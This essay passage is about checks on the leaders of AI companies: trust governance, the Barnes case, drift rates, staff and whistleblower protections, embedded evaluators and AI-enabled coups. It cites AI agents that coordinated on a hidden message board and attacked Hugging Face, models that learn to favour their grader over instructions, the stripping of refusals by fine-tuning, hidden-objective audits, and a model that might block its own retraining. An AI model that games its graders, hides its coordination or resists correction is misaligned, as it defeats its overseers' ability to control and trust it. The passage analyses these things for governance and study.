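Albert Barnes left much clearer instructions. He collected paintings by Cézanne, Matisse, Renoir and others, and hung them in a gallery in Lower Merion, outside Philadelphia. His 1922 agreement with his foundation required the paintings to stay there exactly as he had arranged them. He died in 1951. By 1998 the foundation had spent the last of its endowment, after years of lawsuits, quarrels among its trustees, and restrictions imposed by Barnes and the local authorities, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court ruling could influence restrictions donors place on bequests*.

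In September 2002 the trustees asked a Pennsylvania court to change the terms of Albert Barnes's trust. Three other foundations had offered a rescue worth more than $150 million. In return, the gallery had to move to Philadelphia, the board had to grow from five trustees to 15, and the foundation had to accept other changes that would give it more freedom in running the gallery (Goldman, 2005, *Just What the Doctor Ordered?*). The trustees relied partly on the doctrine of deviation, which lets a court change a trust's terms if following them would defeat its purpose.

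Judge Stanley Ott ruled first on the board, approving the ten extra seats in January 2004 and describing the provisions as "administrative in nature". He was more careful about the move, and asked for evidence that less drastic steps, such as selling land or art that wasn't on display in the gallery, wouldn't work. He allowed the move that December. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004) reported that he thought the foundation would otherwise go broke.

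Changing the size of a board can change who controls it. Ten new trustees can outvote five old ones on every later question, as Henry Ford II found out at his own foundation. A founder who wants her guardians to keep their power should protect the number of seats as firmly as the institution's purpose.

Hardly anybody in court had the job of defending Barnes's wishes. According to an article in Broad Street Review by an opponent of the move, Ott wrote that the attorney general had an "absolute duty to probe, challenge and question" the changes. For most of the case the attorney general was Mike Fisher, who had stopped the sale of Hershey in 2002. Artdaily's *Pennsylvania Judge Hears Arguments Over Moving of the Barnes Foundation* reported that a lawyer for the opponents later called him "essentially a cheerleader" for the move and accused him of pressuring the trustees.

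Lawyers for some of the foundation's students asked the most awkward questions. Ott had allowed the students to oppose the petition but hadn't given them full standing, so they had no right to appeal. When their lawyers asked the foundation's director how much it had raised the previous year, she couldn't say. Guardians with their own counsel might have asked that before agreeing to the rescue.

Judge Ott said he had found "signals" that Barnes expected more people to see the collection after his death. Goldman lived near the new site and wanted the gallery to move there, but still concluded that Pennsylvania's courts were allowing deviations far more freely than the written law did. Ott refused to reopen the case in 2011 (Los Angeles Times, *Barnes Foundation's disputed relocation is upheld by judge*, 2011), and the gallery opened in Philadelphia the next year. Another judge has since let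 the foundation lend up to 20 paintings at a time (ARCS, *The Barnes Foundation can lend its artwork, court rules*). One person tried to object, but the court ruled that he had no standing.

Barnes's trustees overrode his terms with a court's permission, and may have saved the collection by doing so. Like the Reuters trustees, they believed they had to choose between the founder's rule and the institution's survival, and Barnes had not left them enough money to keep following his rule.

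### Estimates of how fast institutions drift

Two famous cases can't show how common drift is. Some researchers have tried to estimate a yearly rate, mainly to decide whether donors should give their money away now or invest it for later. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, the economist Philip Trammell guessed that about 0.5% of institutions intended to last and with fairly clear values lost either their values or their assets each year, so that such institutions typically lasted some 200 years.

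Hoeijmakers (2020), in *The case for investing to give later*, guessed a rate of 2% a year for a strongly committed donor who uses a well-designed legal vehicle. He was working for Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, but the figure was his own. Both he and Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, put the rate at around 10% for individuals in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

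If the rate r stays constant, the chance of remaining faithful for t years is (1 − r)^t, and the estimates imply very different lifetimes.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Chance of staying faithful for five years | Years until the chance falls to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell, long-lived institutions | 0.5% | 0.98 | 45 |
| Hoeijmakers, committed donor with a good legal vehicle | 2% | 0.90 | 11 |
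| Dickens and Hoeijmakers, individuals | 10% | 0.59 | 2 |

All of these numbers are weakly supported. Trammell called his "very tentative" and said it came from a cursory look, with no statistics. He also left out family trusts, which had done badly. Dickens also gives 0.5% for institutions, but he took that figure largely from Trammell, with some support from an estimate of how often nations cease to exist. Hoeijmakers wrote that he had spent hardly any time on most of his estimates. The rate for individuals comes from small surveys of donors, one of which counted people who had merely failed to report their donations. Trustees with legal duties might well do better.

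Old institutions are also hard to classify as successes or failures. Trammell mentions medieval religious orders that began with vows of poverty and owned palaces two centuries later. Reformers broke away to found stricter branches, but the original orders kept the money. A commenter on Dickens's essay pointed out that many institutions have lasted for centuries by changing their values, so drift can be common even when few institutions close.

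Counting failures can mislead in the other direction, because failures often happen together. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* quotes, and disputes, an argument about Islamic endowments. If the chance of a conquest that wipes out endowments is 0.5% a year, one endowment has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If it were split into a billion small ones, a single conquest would still destroy them all, but a historian could easily count a billion failures. Dickens suggests that donors protect themselves by dividing their money among several funds. This works well if the funds drift separately but, like splitting the endowment, gives little protection if a whole movement changes its mind.

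Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) concluded more optimistically that a well-designed fund could mostly avoid drift, for example by being legally required to give its money to charity. But such a requirement only ensures that the money goes to charity, and the Ford and Barnes foundations would both have met it throughout.

### Changing the rules

Anyone who can amend the rules can strip faithful guardians of their powers, and guardians whose values drift can amend the rules themselves. The usual protection is to require a supermajority for amendments. For example, if four of five trustees must agree to weaken a safety rule, any two can block the change. If each trustee independently has an 80% chance of staying faithful, at least two will stay faithful more than 99% of the time.

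The same threshold also blocks good changes. If each trustee has a 0.8 chance of recognising that a rule has become harmful, at least three will recognise it 94% of the time, but at least four will do so only 74% of the time. And if the trustees all drift together, a supermajority gives no extra protection, because four votes are as easy to find as three.

Requiring consent from a second body with different interests protects better against shared drift. If two bodies each have an 80% chance of resisting a bad change, and they drift independently, both will give in only 4% of the time. This works only if their interests actually differ. Anthropic reportedly lets 85% of ordinary shareholders end its trust, which is a very high threshold, but most of those shareholders want the same thing from their shares. A party with a financial stake may also sell its consent, as Rupert Murdoch's children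 eventually did.

Waiting periods protect against decisions that people make under pressure. To amend Sweden's constitution, parliament must pass the same text twice with a general election in between. A company could publish a proposed change, wait a year, and hold a second vote after at least one guardian's term had ended. Few funding rounds or product launches would still be urgent by then. However, AI changes quickly, and a rule can become dangerous in less than a year. The company could let guardians tighten a rule at once and make them wait only to loosen it. Companies rarely describe a change as a loosening, though, so somebody would have to decide which kind each change was.

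Scheduled renewal forces people to reconsider a rule even if nobody wants to. In 1969 Senator Albert Gore Sr. proposed limiting the lifespan of American foundations to 25 years, according to a history from the MacArthur Foundation, but Congress did not adopt the limit. An expiry date is a good way to end a founder's extra votes, but it works poorly for reviewing a guardian, because a guardian who needs the leaders to renew its powers can't risk annoying them. It would be safer to make the review compulsory and let the powers continue unless several separate parties vote to end them.

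### Hard locks and correction

The argument for making some rules impossible to change is that leaders will ask to change them at the worst time, when the rules have become burdensome. The leaders will have good reasons, which they may sincerely believe. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss a version of this for donors, who could bind their future selves by irrevocably giving their money to independent foundations with fixed constitutions.

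Benjamin Franklin's bequest is the best example of a lock that lasted. He left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each, to grow for 200 years after his death. In 1990, Boston received $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million, according to Founders Pledge. The lock was under far less strain than Barnes's, because a date needs very little interpretation and neither city needed the money to survive.

The Rhodes scholarships are the best example on the other side. The podcast's host, Robert Wiblin, raised them with Trammell as a case of too much fidelity. Cecil Rhodes's will reserved the Oxford scholarships for men, and women could not apply until the 1970s, after Parliament had changed the law. The trustees had remained faithful to Rhodes's views on who deserved an education after those views became indefensible. An AI company's founders are also likely to be wrong about something, and it will probably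 happen much sooner.

*Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge* proposed a compromise for a fund that might last for centuries. It suggested fixing the fund's objective in purely moral terms, as "maximum benefit to all sentient beings", and leaving the methods open. Trustees could then respond to new moral ideas, but, as with the Ford Foundation's purpose, almost any use of the money could pass as an attempt to achieve the objective.

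An AI company would probably do better to lock the rules that an outsider could check, such as the number of guardians, who fills each seat, how much notice a change requires and which documents the company must publish. The guardians could then revise the technical rules as they learned more. Even the locked rules would need a narrow exception, since a university that nominates a trustee may close or merge. The trust document could let a court name a replacement for the university but change nothing else.

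## Staff, outside evaluators and AI systems as checks on leaders

A company's leaders also depend on people its charter doesn't mention. Engineers can refuse to build something, researchers can warn the public, and outside testers can publish what they find, even if they own no shares and have no board seat. As AI systems take over more of the work, how they respond to improper orders matters too.

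### Why leaders need their staff

Staff are harder to replace than most guardians, because few people can train a frontier model and rivals are eager to hire them. They also see problems first. For example, an OpenAI team noticed the improvised message board in May 2026, about two months before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

Thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 protesting against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it then published its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The company stayed out of the project, so the staff's pressure passed the one-year test. But employees could not stop Google from dropping the pledge in 2025.

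Staff who could check a leader also have reasons to keep quiet. Much of their pay is in shares, and they may admire their leader enough to use their leverage to support him, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. Contracts can also silence people who leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists published them, and he kept his shares.

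### Letters and resignations

Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because it would not allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon anyway, then tightened the wording on surveillance after a public outcry. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, was not satisfied with the change and resigned in March, but the agreement stayed in place.

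Other resignations have had similarly modest effects. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024 and said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up his team. Eleven days after his statement, OpenAI's board created the SSC. His criticism may have contributed, although the company also faced other pressures. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril. He didn't ask Anthropic to reverse any particular decision, and about two weeks later the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

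An employee can use resignation as a check on leaders only once. After she leaves, she no longer knows what the company is doing, and its leaders can replace her with someone less likely to object.

The largest staff letter so far, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

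The leaders agreed with the letter, so it doesn't show that staff can restrain them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and OpenAI endorsed its aim in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman was also saying publicly that companies might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter asked for government action and didn't commit anyone to stop working if a company refused to slow down.

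The letter may still have made the leaders' next promises easier to make. In September Amodei and Altman both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and several companies signed a White House accord with a similar commitment. The break-in was also pushing them toward these promises, so it is hard to say how much the letter added.

### What California's whistleblower law protects

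Employees can report a danger to the authorities instead of resigning or going to the press. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who do so. The employee must reasonably believe either that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

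An employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her own managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company doesn't have to show it to that director.

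The quarterly reports could be the law's most useful provision for guardians. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors who should receive them, and the chair of OpenAI's SSC is entitled to any safety information that the company's directors get. A guardian could therefore learn of a warning about a message board without knowing to ask, though a quarterly report might come too late.

The law has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a problem would have to rely on general whistleblower laws. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. Someone who saw AI agents passing messages in May 2026 might also have doubted that the danger was specific enough to qualify for protection. The attorney general must start publishing anonymised summaries of reports in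 2027, which should give the first good evidence of how often employees use the law.

Companies also have their own whistleblowing rules. OpenAI bans retaliation, recognises employees' right to contact government agencies, and opened an anonymous phone line in April 2024. Its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, but they work for the leaders a report might accuse. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, compared companies' policies and called OpenAI's the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs.

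### Evaluators inside the building

In the past, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do harm while only the company is using it, and some risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo points out that a test of the final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

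Embedded evaluators work on the company's premises while it develops its models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The company also said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 described the team's access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

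A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than oversight.

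The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people for four months | A team that OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
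| What the company can ask to remove | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What evaluators can reveal about the limits | That the company removed something, and whether findings depended on it | How removals affect the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions |

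Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

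The approved list weakens one of the best reasons for having evaluators on site. An employee who is afraid to report a problem to her manager might mention it to an outsider over lunch, but she is much less likely to if the outsider then has to tell the company. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

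### What METR found, and what readers could see

METR had been working at Anthropic for two months when the company announced the arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

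METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

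Nobody outside the company could have made that correction without an insider's access. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help rivals. That concern is reasonable, since details of how a company speeds up its research are commercially valuable as well as central to the risk. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, though, because they can't check it against the missing evidence.

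More worryingly, Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

### Seeing a problem without being able to stop it

Outside evaluators have no power to halt a training run or a release. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors, and the regulators can order a bank to make changes. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also cites METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

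The companies choose their evaluators as well. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) described negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication. One proposal would have had company employees watch evaluators work. Another would have barred evaluators from working at rival laboratories at the same time. This would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company's goodwill.

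Embedded evaluation therefore fails the first test of a constraint, because leaders can end it without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI's leaders could simply let the Apollo and Transluce pilots expire. Ending an arrangement like METR's after an unfavourable report would be embarrassing, which may deter leaders who care about their reputation. It would do less to deter leaders whose values had changed, or who thought rivals were about to overtake them.

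Evaluators are much more useful if they report to a guardian that can act. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the SSC and can take disputes to it directly. The committee can halt a release but has little visible staff, so it benefits from Transluce's technical staff, who have no power to halt one. Anthropic's trustees could seek something similar by using their right to information to request METR's full reports. A guardian that receives such a report would also find it harder to claim later that nobody had warned it.

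### Leaders who need fewer people

Staff can restrain leaders only while leaders need them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. People who seize power illegitimately have so far needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse or raise the alarm. AI systems could replace those people. Leaders could make the systems loyal to themselves, openly or in secret, and restrict the most capable ones to a small group. The paper is mainly about control of a country, but the same reasoning applies to a company.

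Suppose a leader's plan needs the help of n people, and each independently has a probability q of exposing it. The probability that nobody does is

P = (1 − q)ⁿ

If each person involved has an independent 1% chance of revealing a plan, a plan that needs 700 people has less than a 0.1% chance of staying secret. With 100 people the chance is 37%, and with ten it is 90%. A leader who needs only ten people can also pick the most loyal ones, who are less likely to reveal it.

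Work at Anthropic is moving quickly to AI. The company reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. But people still direct and review the work, and Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck, so neither figure means that Anthropic could do without nine tenths of its engineers. For the moment, a walkout by a few people who supervise many agents might do more damage than a walkout of the same size would have done in 2023.

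Employees' other advantage, knowing what is happening, is already weakening. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, according to Wilmers and colleagues. An engineer who skims the work of several agents, rather than writing the code herself, could help build something she would have refused to build if she had known what it was for.

Depending less on staff could also help guardians. The staff revolt of 2023 worked because employees could leave, but AI agents can't resign. If agents did most of the work, a board could dismiss a chief executive and keep the company running. Whoever controlled the agents' accounts and computers at the time would have the advantage, so guardians would need to secure that control before announcing the dismissal.

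### Rules trained into models

If AI systems replace the people who might have refused, developers can train the systems to refuse as well. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should behave and makes this argument. It tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, the power remains subject to real checks, and the people involved are acting openly.

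A rule like this could make a leader's plan harder to carry out even if no guardian learned of it. Many copies of a model could be working in a company at once, and each could refuse to help. But the copies share the same training, so unlike 700 employees, they would probably all make the same mistake or fall for the same trick.

Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution and train a new model on the revised version. The constitution covers the company's general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully follow it. Developers commonly keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals, for safety testing. Refusals can also be removed cheaply from a finished model. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed many of them from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer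 models may be more resistant, but their developers have far more access to them than Qi's team had to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A rule can fail even if nobody rewrites it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI which found that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour whatever their grader preferred over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. Outsiders therefore need tests to find out what a model learned, since a published rule shows only what the developer wanted.

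Such tests are possible but depend heavily on what the auditors can access. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. A model's secret loyalty to a leader might be harder to find, because somebody would have tried to hide it from this kind of audit.

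The OpenAI pilots focus on whether models work against their developer. To check the developer's leaders, evaluators would also have to test whether a model would help those leaders do something illegitimate. They would need to run these tests on the versions the leaders use, including any that never reach the public.

### When a model refuses the wrong people

A model that can refuse its developer could also obstruct a legitimate correction. For example, trustees might discover a dangerous flaw in a model's values and order the company to retrain it. If the model could resist whenever it judged its overseers to be wrong, its flawed values could lead it to block the retraining, and nobody would be able to correct or remove it.

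An AI system could also misjudge who is behaving legitimately. OpenAI's directors planned Altman's dismissal in secret, though they had the right to dismiss him, so a model that treated secrecy as a sign of a power grab might have declined to help them. A chief executive could exploit this by telling the company's AI agents that the board was acting improperly, and the agents would have few ways to check this.

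Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can decline to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but it shouldn't deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist retraining and shutdown. Even if the company's official processes engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude is meant to become passive rather than fight back. This limits the harm a mistaken refusal can do, since people can still do the refused task themselves or retrain the model.

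A leader who controls training can remove a model's refusal to help them take power illegitimately. The more readily a model accepts correction, the less it can restrain whoever can correct it. Making the model resist correction would be dangerous, because its judgment may be wrong and nobody can yet reliably verify its values. A company could instead restrict who may change the model. It could require a guardian's consent before anyone weakens the rules on illegitimate power, record training changes in a log that no single executive can alter, and let evaluators compare internal versions of the model with the published rules.
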